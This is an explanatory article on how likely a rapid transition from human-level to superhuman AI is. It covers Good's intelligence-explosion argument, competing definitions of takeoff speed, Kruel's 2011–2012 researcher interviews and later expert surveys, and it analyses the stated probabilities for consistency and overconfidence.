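# The chance of a rapid step from human-level to superhuman AI, and when such estimates are overconfident

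## What is being estimated

Human-level AI is about as good as a skilled human at general reasoning, including science, engineering and programming. Superhuman AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters have argued for decades about how long the transition from the first to the second would take, if it happens. Much of the literature calls this subject "takeoff speed". Some think the transition could take hours, while others doubt that five years would be nearly enough. The probabilities that researchers have given for a rapid transition range from almost zero to 90%.

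### A conditional probability

Write H for the statement that human-level AI exists, and T for the length of the transition. The disputed quantity is then

P(T ≤ t | H)

or, in words, the probability that the transition takes no longer than t, given that human-level AI exists. Someone who doubts that anybody will ever build human-level AI can still answer, just as an engineer who expects a dam to hold can still work out how fast the valley would flood if it broke. T can also be infinite. Human-level AI might exist for good without anything far better ever following it, so the probability need not climb to 1 however large t becomes.

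The chance of a rapid step from human-level to superhuman AI is a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. Muehlhauser (2012), in a survey chapter with Anna Salamon, made separate claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that *if* people create it, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superintelligence would become technologically feasible not long after human-level AI. In a postscript of March 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. These views are consistent, because he could doubt that human-level AI would arrive by then and still expect a short transition after it. Someone could also consistently expect human-level AI in three years, followed by decades of slow improvement.

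Combining the two estimates into one can hide large disagreements. Suppose Ann gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, an 80% chance of a transition to superhuman AI within five years. Ben gives 90% and 5%. Ann's chance that both things happen is 8% and Ben's is 4.5%, so they look like two sceptics who roughly agree, even though they disagree sharply about both how likely human-level AI is by 2040 and how likely a rapid transition would be after it.

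Timing and takeoff speed can still influence each other. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, laid them out as a two-by-two matrix, with human-level AI soon or late and takeoff slow or fast. He added that an early arrival probably makes for a slower takeoff because there would be less of a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power beyond what the first human-level AI needs that it could use at once. If he is right, it isn't enough to condition a forecast on human-level AI existing. A careful estimate may also vary widely with what hardware the AI runs on and what it has access to.

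The period t needs stating too. Call it the window: the period within which the transition must be complete for a forecast to come true. Interviews with AI researchers in 2011 and 2012 used windows of hours, days and under five years. These windows nest inside one another. Any transition that is over within hours is also over within days, and any that is over within days is over within five years, so

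P(T within hours | H) ≤ P(T within days | H) ≤ P(T within five years | H).

A forecaster who gives 10% for days and 5% for five years has made a mistake, whatever she believes about AI, because a transition that takes days also falls within five years. Such nested estimates also imply probabilities the forecaster didn't state. Someone who gives 5% for hours, 10% for days and 60% for five years has put 50% on a transition that takes longer than days but finishes within five years, and 40% on one that takes longer still or never finishes. Estimates of 2% and 60% may not conflict if the 2% was for hours and the 60% for five years.

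A forecaster is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should occur. She is overconfident when her probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than her evidence or record supports. An estimate of 1% for a rapid transition can therefore be as overconfident as an estimate of 99%.

### Good's argument

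The main reason for expecting a short transition goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and each new machine could then design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

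The argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that makes progress much faster than human researchers alone would. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary that an online reading group used for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates how recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff search the web, so the improvement speeds up their work on the next one. But if they spend only a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time, the gain is 0.05%, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. For the loop to matter, the product has to do a large share of the work of improving itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the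 point at which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", and it can be challenged on at least three points.

One is the starting point. Good's machine is already far better than any human when the argument begins, so the 1965 version strictly covers only what happens after superhuman AI exists. An earlier sketch, Good (1962), fits the transition better because its loop starts close to human level. It supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for a small percentage more in cost, one with that of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The sketch also relies on a guess that going from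 an ordinary mind to Newton's would add little to the cost.

Another is the size of each gain. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the needed assumption the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If the thesis holds and every generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations bring a hundredfold improvement on the chosen scale, though choosing a scale is a problem of its own. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, each machine still builds a better one forever, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

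The argument also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Those 49 generations take two days if each needs an hour, four years if each needs a month, and about half a century if each needs a year. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. In a uranium pile, k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. Enrico Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them k would not have been above 1. Had k been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two processes with the same gain per cycle could differ in speed by a factor of about a thousand because their cycles take different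 lengths of time.

Cycles might also shorten as the process goes on. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years, and human-level AIs running on those processors take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, when speed would in theory become infinite. In practice something would stop the acceleration first, such as the limits of physics or the time it takes to build a chip factory, so the four years should not be read as a forecast. But the series shows how a transition could be short even if no machine ever had a cleverer idea than its human predecessors.

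Recent versions of the argument tend to count research labour instead of positing a single machine that redesigns itself. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect the research effort supplied by AI systems to grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and their running efficiency grows tenfold. While AI contributes little, its growth barely affects the total. Once it matches the human contribution, one more year at that rate would multiply the combined effort about thirteen times. Their conclusion, a century of progress in under ten years, concerns technology in general. Whether AI itself would improve at a similar pace depends on how much progress extra research effort produces.

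### Fast, moderate and slow

Bostrom's 2014 book sorted transitions into three classes that most later writers know, even when they do not use them. As *Superintelligence 6* gives them, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A transition of three weeks falls between two of the classes, which suggests that Bostrom meant them as rough markers.)

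The terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" can mislead, because other authors define them differently. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

| Length of the transition | Bostrom's class | Cotton-Barratt and Ord's class | Complete within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Fast | Fast | Yes |
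| Six months | Moderate | Fast | Yes |
| Three years | Moderate | Slow | Yes |
| Thirty years | Slow | Slow | No |

A person who believes in "slow takeoff" may expect AI to go from human-level to superhuman in three years, and would answer "very likely" when asked whether the step will take less than five. Estimates are easier to compare when they include a number of days or years.

### When the clock starts, and when it stops

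T is a length of time, so it needs a beginning and an end, and neither is easy to fix.

The starting point is hard to identify because machines do not become as good as humans at everything at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists some of what AI systems had done by autumn 2026. OpenAI had used one to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI had also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check, and had helped to move a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Few people could do any one of these things. Yet the report describes current models as not yet general enough to count as human-level, even by its fairly low standard of matching the median person on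 most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that meets this standard to be superhuman at many tasks already.

Whether the transition counts as rapid can then depend entirely on the choice of starting point. Suppose AI overtakes skilled humans at mathematics in 2026, at programming in 2027 and at running long projects without supervision in 2032, and is far better than the best humans at nearly everything by 2033. The transition takes seven years if measured from the first of these events, but only one year if measured from when the last weak skill catches up. A forecast of "within five years" would be false by the first measure and true by the second. If AI is already far enough ahead in everything else when its weakest skill reaches human level, a transition measured from that point takes almost no time, even without a sudden jump in ability.

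Many forecasts start from "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but the label doesn't identify a single starting point. Genewein and colleagues use it for the median human level, while Altman uses it for systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a later milestone. The definition of human-level AI above requires the ability of a skilled professional, a higher standard than the median person, so the period it measures also starts later than Genewein and colleagues' does.

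Definitions of the end of the transition also differ. In 1998, Bostrom defined "superintelligence" as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He compared it with individual people, and excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must work perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, since otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence first and let it do the work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow an economic definition as an alternative, in which the transition ends when AI does almost all economically productive work. That could happen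 well after AI becomes capable of the work, since firms and laws have to change before machines take over most jobs.

Speed also complicates what counts as superhuman. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that faster processors alone, with no new software, would turn a human-level AI into one with about the same abilities as a human brain but thinking many times faster. He called this "weak superintelligence". An AI that does a year's ordinary research in a week would transform a laboratory, and a forecaster might reasonably call it superhuman. But if it makes the same mistakes as a competent human and has no better ideas, a forecaster who defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains would say the step is not yet complete.

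## The 2011–2012 interviews and their answers

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing AI researchers and others about the risks of AI and publishing their replies. Many LessWrong readers took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and Kruel wanted to know what academics thought of it. Among other questions, he asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one "within a matter of hours/days/< 5 years". Answers for the five-year window ranged from zero to 90%.

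Kruel's interviews were informal. In his email, which LessWrong reproduces, he explained that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic affiliation. He wrote to people who had many citations or a Wikipedia entry, who turned up in searches for terms such as "reinforcement learning", or whom readers suggested. He wrote first to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who never answered. Kruel published every reply he had permission to publish. LessWrong's list of the interviews names 36 people, most of them computer scientists. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013, and the answers below come from its first two years.

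### How the question changed

The earliest wording of the question is in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, which Kruel posted as XiXiDu in June 2011. Schmidhuber is a computer scientist who designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is useful. Kruel asked him how likely it was that a human-level AI, or even a "sub-human level" one, would raise itself to massive superhuman intelligence in hours or days. Schmidhuber answered that the probability was "high for the next few decades," mostly because some of his group's work seemed to be almost there.

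Schmidhuber's answer is hard to interpret. Kruel asked about a step lasting hours or days, but Schmidhuber answered in decades, so he may have been estimating the chance that human-level AI would appear at all and then improve quickly, rather than the chance that it would improve quickly once it existed. It's also unclear whether he would have said "high" if asked only about hours.

Daniel Burfoot, a LessWrong reader who commented on the interview, answered a better version of the question. It assumed that a "human-level AI on supercomputer with Internet connection" already existed, and it had separate probabilities for hours, days and "years". But "years" could mean two or twenty, and a supercomputer might run the AI at human speed or a thousand times faster. At the faster speed, the AI would get almost three years of thinking done in a day.

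Kruel closed both gaps in later emails. The AI now ran "at human-level speed" with a 100 gigabit internet connection, and the longest window became "< 5 years". (In some of the emails he wrote "100 GB", which normally means gigabytes. If he meant an amount per second in both cases, some respondents were imagining a connection eight times as fast as others were. Probably nobody's answer depended on it.)

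A more serious problem was that Kruel now asked the question both as a sentence and as a set of formulas, and the two didn't match. The sentence required the AI to modify itself and reach "massive" superhuman intelligence, while the formulas mentioned only "superhuman intelligence". Abram Demski, then a PhD student in computer science, told Kruel that a system like this might become superhuman within five years, "but not massively". His answer of "very near zero" therefore fits the sentence, but he might have given a much higher number for the formulas.

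The formula also left out self-modification, which the sentence included. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected the people who understood the first human-level AI to scale it up to something significantly superhuman. He thought the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. If a team scaled it up this way in four years, a forecast based on the formula would come true, but a strict reader of the sentence would say that the AI hadn't done it by itself.

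Respondents complained most about the phrase "human level". Demski noted that it could mean a child's level or an adult's. If Kruel meant a child's, he said, "add 20 years", because a system that learned as slowly as people do might need that long to reach an adult's level. William Uther, another AI researcher, asked whether Kruel meant the system before or after its 20 years of learning. He added that a system with human-level ability should behave like a human, and that years of having an internet connection had not made him superhuman.

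In the last version, Kruel asked about an AI with "professional" competence at general reasoning, including science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which ruled out the child. After a reader objected that no machine would match people at all of these at once, he added that the AI could be better than humans, "perhaps unevenly". But he also dropped the formulas, and with them the conditions about speed and the internet connection, so respondents could again assume any hardware they liked.

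Some LessWrong readers disliked the whole exercise. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, singled out the self-modification question as "unlikely to yield helpful responses and likely to make you seem uninformed". He thought Kruel should instead ask directly about one or a few of the things the answer depended on, and he worried that loaded questions would make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments later. Carl Shulman, who also worked on AI risk, had already warned Kruel that a short, unsolicited email is a poor introduction to the subject and might put people off it.

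A LessWrong wiki page, *Interview series on risks from AI*, for a time introduced the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel objected that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times, though he didn't agree with every suggestion. LessWrong's revision notes confirm at least that he asked for help before the interviews began, so the charge of carelessness seems unfair. But because he kept improving the wording, the people he interviewed did not all answer the same question.

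One reader suggested splitting each hypothetical question in two, so that respondents first said how likely the assumption was and then what would follow from it. Several replies show why that would have helped. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, wrote that "right now it seems like a far out possibility", which sounds like a judgment about whether anyone will build human-level AI soon rather than about what would happen in the five years after somebody did.

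### The answers in figures

| Respondent | Hours | Days | Five years | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford AI pioneer | 5% | 50% | 90% | Assumed "this century" and measured ability by jobs |
| Michael Littman, reinforcement-learning researcher | About 0 | About 0 | 1% | |
| Daniel Burfoot, LessWrong commenter | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | AI on a supercomputer; last window "years" |
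| Abram Demski, PhD student | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | For "massively" superhuman AI |
| Demski's second answer | 1% | 5% | 90% | If the AI copies itself or gains computing power |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | |
| Pat Hayes, AI researcher | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Monica Anderson, AI company founder | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | |
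| Richard Carrier, historian | Near 0 | Near 0 | 33% or more | If human-level AI appeared the next day and someone funded the work |
| Eray Ozkural, computer scientist | – | – | 10% | For AI a thousand times faster than a human |

The table treats Finin's answer, "0.0001/0.0001/0.01", as probabilities. If he meant percentages, all three are a hundred times lower. Carrier also gave at least 67% for ten years and at least 90% for 25. His figures depended heavily on when the process started. If human-level AI were first built fifty years later, when he supposed hardware would be far easier to make, he gave at least a 90% chance of superhuman AI within days.

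Ozkural's 10% estimate applied to a demanding standard. He thought that faster computers alone would make the AI 20 to 30 times as fast as a human within five years if Moore's law continued. (This requires speed to double every 12 to 14 months. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be less than sixfold.) So he was fairly confident of an AI that did a month's thinking in a day or two, and doubtful only about one that did nearly three years' worth. Someone with the same beliefs who counted the slower machine as superhuman would give a far higher probability.

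Nilsson's answer is the most informative because his probabilities are well above zero for all three windows. Each window includes the shorter ones, so his answer implies a 5% chance that the transition takes hours, 45% that it takes days, 40% that it takes longer than days but less than five years, and 10% that it takes longer still or never happens.

His figures also say what he should think as time passes. Suppose human-level AI arrives and nothing dramatic happens in the first days. This removes the 50% he gave to transitions of hours or days. Of the 50% that remains, 40 points lie inside the five-year window, so the chance that the transition still finishes within five years is

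(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%.

A first week without superhuman AI would have lowered Nilsson's confidence only slightly, from 90% to 80%. The same calculation for Burfoot gives (0.03 − 0.001) / 0.999, or about 2.9%, hardly any change from 3%, because he hadn't expected anything to happen in the first days. He doubted that ability comes from multiplying intelligence by computing power, since human ability also relies on culture, vision and skilled hands.

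Nilsson's 90% is 90 times Littman's 1%, but a ratio of probabilities understates how far apart they are. It leaves out the other side of the disagreement, which is that Littman gave 99% to the transition taking longer than five years or never happening, and Nilsson gave that only 10%. Odds take in both. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

- Nilsson: 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, or 9 to 1 in favour
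- Littman: 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99, or 99 to 1 against

Dividing the first by the second gives 9 × 99 = 891. Nilsson's odds for the five-year window were 891 times Littman's.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bringing Littman to Nilsson's view would therefore take evidence 891 times as likely if a five-year transition was coming as if it wasn't. About ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the transition was coming, would be enough. Littman thought an AI would have to learn by experimenting in the real world, but at least one LessWrong reader was surprised that he went as low as 1%.

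The gap is harder to measure for the window of days, because Littman wrote only "epsilon", a mathematician's word for an arbitrarily small quantity. Burfoot gave a number, 0.1%, which means odds of 999 to 1 against. Nilsson's 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so their odds differ by a factor of 999. For the longest window, Nilsson said 90% and Burfoot said 3%, so their odds differ by a factor of 291.

### What Nilsson was measuring

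Some of the factor of 891 may come from definitions. Nilsson called his replies "maybe hasty" and changed the question in two ways before giving his figures.

He replaced superhuman intelligence with his own "employment test", which measures the share of human jobs that machines could do. He had already set the threshold for human-level AI at about 80% of jobs, done as well as people do them or better, but he never set one for superhuman AI. If he had in mind a rise from 80% of jobs to nearly all of them, a machine could complete the step by doing every job about as well as a competent employee, without being far better than the best humans at anything. Littman gave his 1% estimate for superhuman intelligence without using such a test. The two men could have agreed about what AI would be able to do after five years and still given very different numbers.

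Nilsson also assumed that Kruel meant "sometime during this century". He probably meant that human-level AI would arrive at some point before 2100 and that the five years would run from then, which makes 90% the conditional estimate Kruel wanted. Elsewhere in the interview, he gave human-level AI, by his test, a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If he also meant 90% as the chance that both the arrival and the rapid transition would happen this century, the chance of a rapid transition given an arrival would be 0.90 / 0.90, or 100%. That seems too certain for someone who had just left room for doubt in every other answer.

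Demski's two answers are at least as far apart as Nilsson's and Littman's, so a single assumption can matter as much as the choice of expert. He put the chance of a massively superhuman AI within five years at "very near zero" because he expected computing power to run short, and at 90% if the system copied itself or got more computing power in some other way. If "very near zero" means 1% or less, changing that one assumption raised his odds by a factor of at least 891.

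With that assumption changed, Demski and Nilsson agreed about the chance of a transition within five years, but Demski gave 5% for a transition within days and Nilsson gave 50%. Demski's lower answer for days does not mean Demski was more sceptical about the longer period. If the first days passed without a transition, Demski's chance for the rest of the five years would be 85 / 95, or about 89%, compared with 80% for Nilsson.

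### The answers in words

Many respondents gave no number. One of them, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote "It won't happen" and said this had nothing to do with internet connections or speeds. He called the question "rather silly" and thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" was largely meaningless, because every living species has evolved for the same length of time and copes well in its own niche. If he rejected the concept, his "won't happen" may be as much a way of declining to answer as an estimate of zero.

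Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in how computers represent knowledge, said that the chance was "good", because a human-level AI ought to learn what humans know more quickly than humans do. He didn't say which time window he meant. His reason also covers only learning what humans already know. A single mind that knew everything in every textbook would know more than any one person, but it wouldn't necessarily have better ideas than the best physicists.

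Like the imaginary Ann in the earlier example, Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona thought human-level AI was a long way off but expected a short transition after it. He considered human-level competence at general reasoning the field's greatest challenge and "still well beyond our grasp". Yet he was "quite sure" that anything able to read and understand what it read would become vastly more generative than humans within days, weeks or months.

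Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI himself, had never found the self-modification scenario convincing and thought that every version of it included wrong or unsupported assumptions. He agreed that AI could solve more problems than people can by getting better hardware and learning more, but he doubted that it could be substantially better in the principles that define intelligence. In his view, an AI could do far more than any human without being more intelligent in this sense, so it isn't obvious whether he would have said that such an AI had what Kruel called "vastly superhuman capabilities".

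Richard Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College in New York State, gave the highest answer, "near certainty", unless the builders had used "dumb techniques". Laurent Orseau, an AI researcher, compared the task with improving a complete copy of a human brain running on a computer. He expected relatively slow progress and no sudden explosion, because natural selection would probably have found any easy way to improve the brain's software by now. He still thought people might need to prepare for a sudden explosion.

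Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University in Australia, said the chance of a rapid step depended on how researchers reached human level. If they did it by recording a brain in minute detail and imitating it, he put the chance at about 0%, because they wouldn't understand why the resulting mind worked and so would have little idea how to improve it. If they got there through a better understanding of intelligence, he found the speed hard to guess. The independent scientist J. Storrs Hall also refused to give a single figure, and said everything depended on how cheap computing was when the process began.

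Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, also declined to guess. He wrote that self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power. His answer expresses more uncertainty than most of the numbers in the table.

### Who answered

These replies don't show what AI researchers in general believed. Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing whom to write to, and the published list names those who replied but doesn't include the number who didn't. People with strong feelings about the subject, whether enthusiastic or annoyed, had more reason to answer a stranger's email. Kruel also interviewed Demski because of feedback from LessWrong, and Carrier said he supported the Singularity Institute, a research group that had long warned about an intelligence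 explosion.

The answers weren't fully independent of one another either. Each email listed the people Kruel had already interviewed, whose replies were online. Bentley, in the second batch, said he agreed with Pat Hayes, who was in the first.

Personal stakes may have pushed some answers upwards. In the discussion of the Schmidhuber interview, Shulman recalled an earlier survey at a conference on general AI, in which forecasts for human-level AI clustered within the researchers' own careers and dropped sharply after that. He suspected that people in the field tend to think their own approach has a good chance of working and that, if it fails, nobody else's will succeed for a long time. Schmidhuber referred to his own group's work in his reply, which fits this pattern but isn't enough to establish it.

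Another commenter replied to complaints about the experts' poor forecasting record by calling the series "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission", which is about right. The interviews show that by 2012 people who had worked on AI for decades held views as far apart as Nilsson's and Littman's, and they record some of the reasons. They can't show which view was more common, let alone which was correct. They are also old. Several respondents used IBM's Watson, which had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as their example of what AI could do.

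Averaging the figures doesn't solve these problems. The median of the ten people's five-year estimates in the table, using Demski's first answer, is 1%. But it leaves out Loosemore's "near certainty", Cohen's "quite sure" and Bentley's flat refusal, because none of them gave a number. If Nilsson, like Minsky, had not answered the email, the highest figure apart from Demski's second answer would have been Carrier's 33% or more.

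## What larger surveys and forecasting panels say

Four surveys between 2012 and 2023 asked AI researchers how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far better than humans. In all four, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that the transition would take two years or less.

The four covered periods of two years and 30 years, but not hours, days or five years. A step completed within a shorter period is also completed within any longer one, so if respondents were consistent, their median would be at most 10% for hours or days, and between the two-year and 30-year figures for five years.

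### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Bostrom ran the earliest of the four with another philosopher, Vincent Müller. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that they invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses, a rate of 31%. They avoided the phrase "human-level", which they thought elusive and likely to put some respondents off. Instead they defined "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". (One expert still wrote back to say that he or she didn't know what a typical human was.)

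Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The overall medians were 10% and 75%, but the four groups they invited gave quite different answers.

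| Group | Replies | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The 75% depends heavily on the second group, which supplied 42% of the responses. No other group's median was above 60%. The second group's members had attended conferences about building general AI, which most AI researchers at the time were not trying to do. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, which probably explains why those groups replied much more often. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this problem in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion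 about Technological Unemployment* (2017), noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. People who go to such conferences may have thought harder about the question than anyone else, but they are also more likely to believe in the goal. The two-year figure depends less on who answered, ranging only from 5% to 15% across the groups.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run a larger survey four times. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so unlike Kruel's emails, it gave people with strong opinions about superhuman AI no special reason to reply. Respondents were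 somewhat more junior than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1.

The 2022 round had about 700 participants, according to AI Impacts. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). To keep the survey short, they put each question to a random subset of participants, and about 280 answered the one about the transition. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions were identical in the three rounds, which makes the answers easy to compare.

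| Survey | Respondents | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 in the whole survey | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 213–214 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 281–282 | 10% | 60% |

AI Impacts borrowed the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly. Its HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". AI Impacts then asked how likely it was that AI would be *vastly* better than humans at all tasks 2 and 30 years later. AI that already beats human workers at everything is closer to that level than AI that matches a typical person in most jobs, so AI Impacts' respondents should, other things being equal, have given higher probabilities than Müller and Bostrom's. Instead they gave the same probability for two years and a lower one for thirty. Perhaps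 machine-learning researchers were more sceptical, as the 5% and 50% from the most-cited authors suggest. Or perhaps many people in both surveys answered from a general impression of "human-level AI" and paid little attention to the definition.

The two-year median also stayed at 10% while opinion about the arrival of HLMI changed a great deal. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. One year later it gave 2047. So AI researchers as a group came to expect human-level AI much sooner without coming to expect a faster step beyond it. (The 10% may look steadier than it is, because people like round numbers and someone who moved from 8% to 12% might write 10% both times.)

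AI Impacts published a fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The answers date from December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, about 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Their 50% date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio doesn't give their answers about the transition, so the comparison in the table stops at 2023. It does report that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. This matters here because those researchers see most directly how much AI helps with AI research.

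The 2-year and 30-year answers allow a rough guess at the five-year figure. Take the 2023 medians, 10% and 60%, and assume that the yearly chance of completing the transition is constant after the second year. The chance that it hasn't happened has to fall from 90% to 40% over 28 years, which works out at a little under 3% a year. Three such years after year two, it is

0.90 × 0.9715³ ≈ 0.825,

so the chance of a transition within five years is about 17%. Someone who thinks that the transition will come early if it comes at all would put more of the probability in the first years. Even so, 17% is a long way from both Littman's 1% and Nilsson's 90%.

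### Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

AI Impacts also asked directly about the intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent put the chance that this argument was "broadly correct" at "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

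That seems hard to reconcile with a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years, but the questions differ in three ways. The argument covers five years, not two. It concerns the speed of technological progress, which could rise tenfold because millions of machines were doing ordinary research, even if none of them were much smarter than a person. It also claims only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent might be certain that it could and still doubt that it would.

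A third question asked for the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI. The median was 20% in all three rounds, twice the figure for vastly better AI. The medians suggest that researchers thought a burst of new technology more likely than a machine far above human ability, though they don't show how many individuals held both views.

### What a median of 10% means

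A median of 10% means that half the respondents gave 10% or less and half gave 10% or more, not that 10% of them expect the event. People who discussed Müller and Bostrom's survey online made this mistake and drew opposite conclusions. One wrote that only 10% of the experts thought AI could become strongly superhuman within two years, and took this as evidence that experts rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. Another was surprised that as many as 10% endorsed so fast a transition.

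Consider five invented respondents who estimate the chance of a transition within two years:

| Ada | Bram | Chika | Dov | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 70% | 92% |

The median is Chika's 10%, and nobody else's estimate is near it. Two of the five think the transition will probably happen within two years, and two others think it almost impossible. The mean is 35%. If Dov and Elena lowered their estimates to 11% and 12%, nobody would expect a fast transition any more and the mean would drop to about 7%, but the median would still be 10%.

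The actual answers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey were spread out too. For two years, a quarter of the respondents gave an estimate of 1% or less, which is odds of at least 99 to 1 against, and another quarter gave 25% or more, which is odds of at most 3 to 1 against. The odds at 1% and 25% differ by a factor of 33. Nilsson's and Littman's estimates were much further apart, but they were the extremes of a small group, whereas about half of the 2016 respondents were at or beyond one of these two points.

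In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean estimate for a step within two years was 19%, almost double the median, because a minority gave high figures. One commenter who went through the data counted 15 of 163 respondents who put the chance above 50%. That is 9%, so "about 10% of them expect it" is nearly right here, but only by coincidence, as the invented respondents show.

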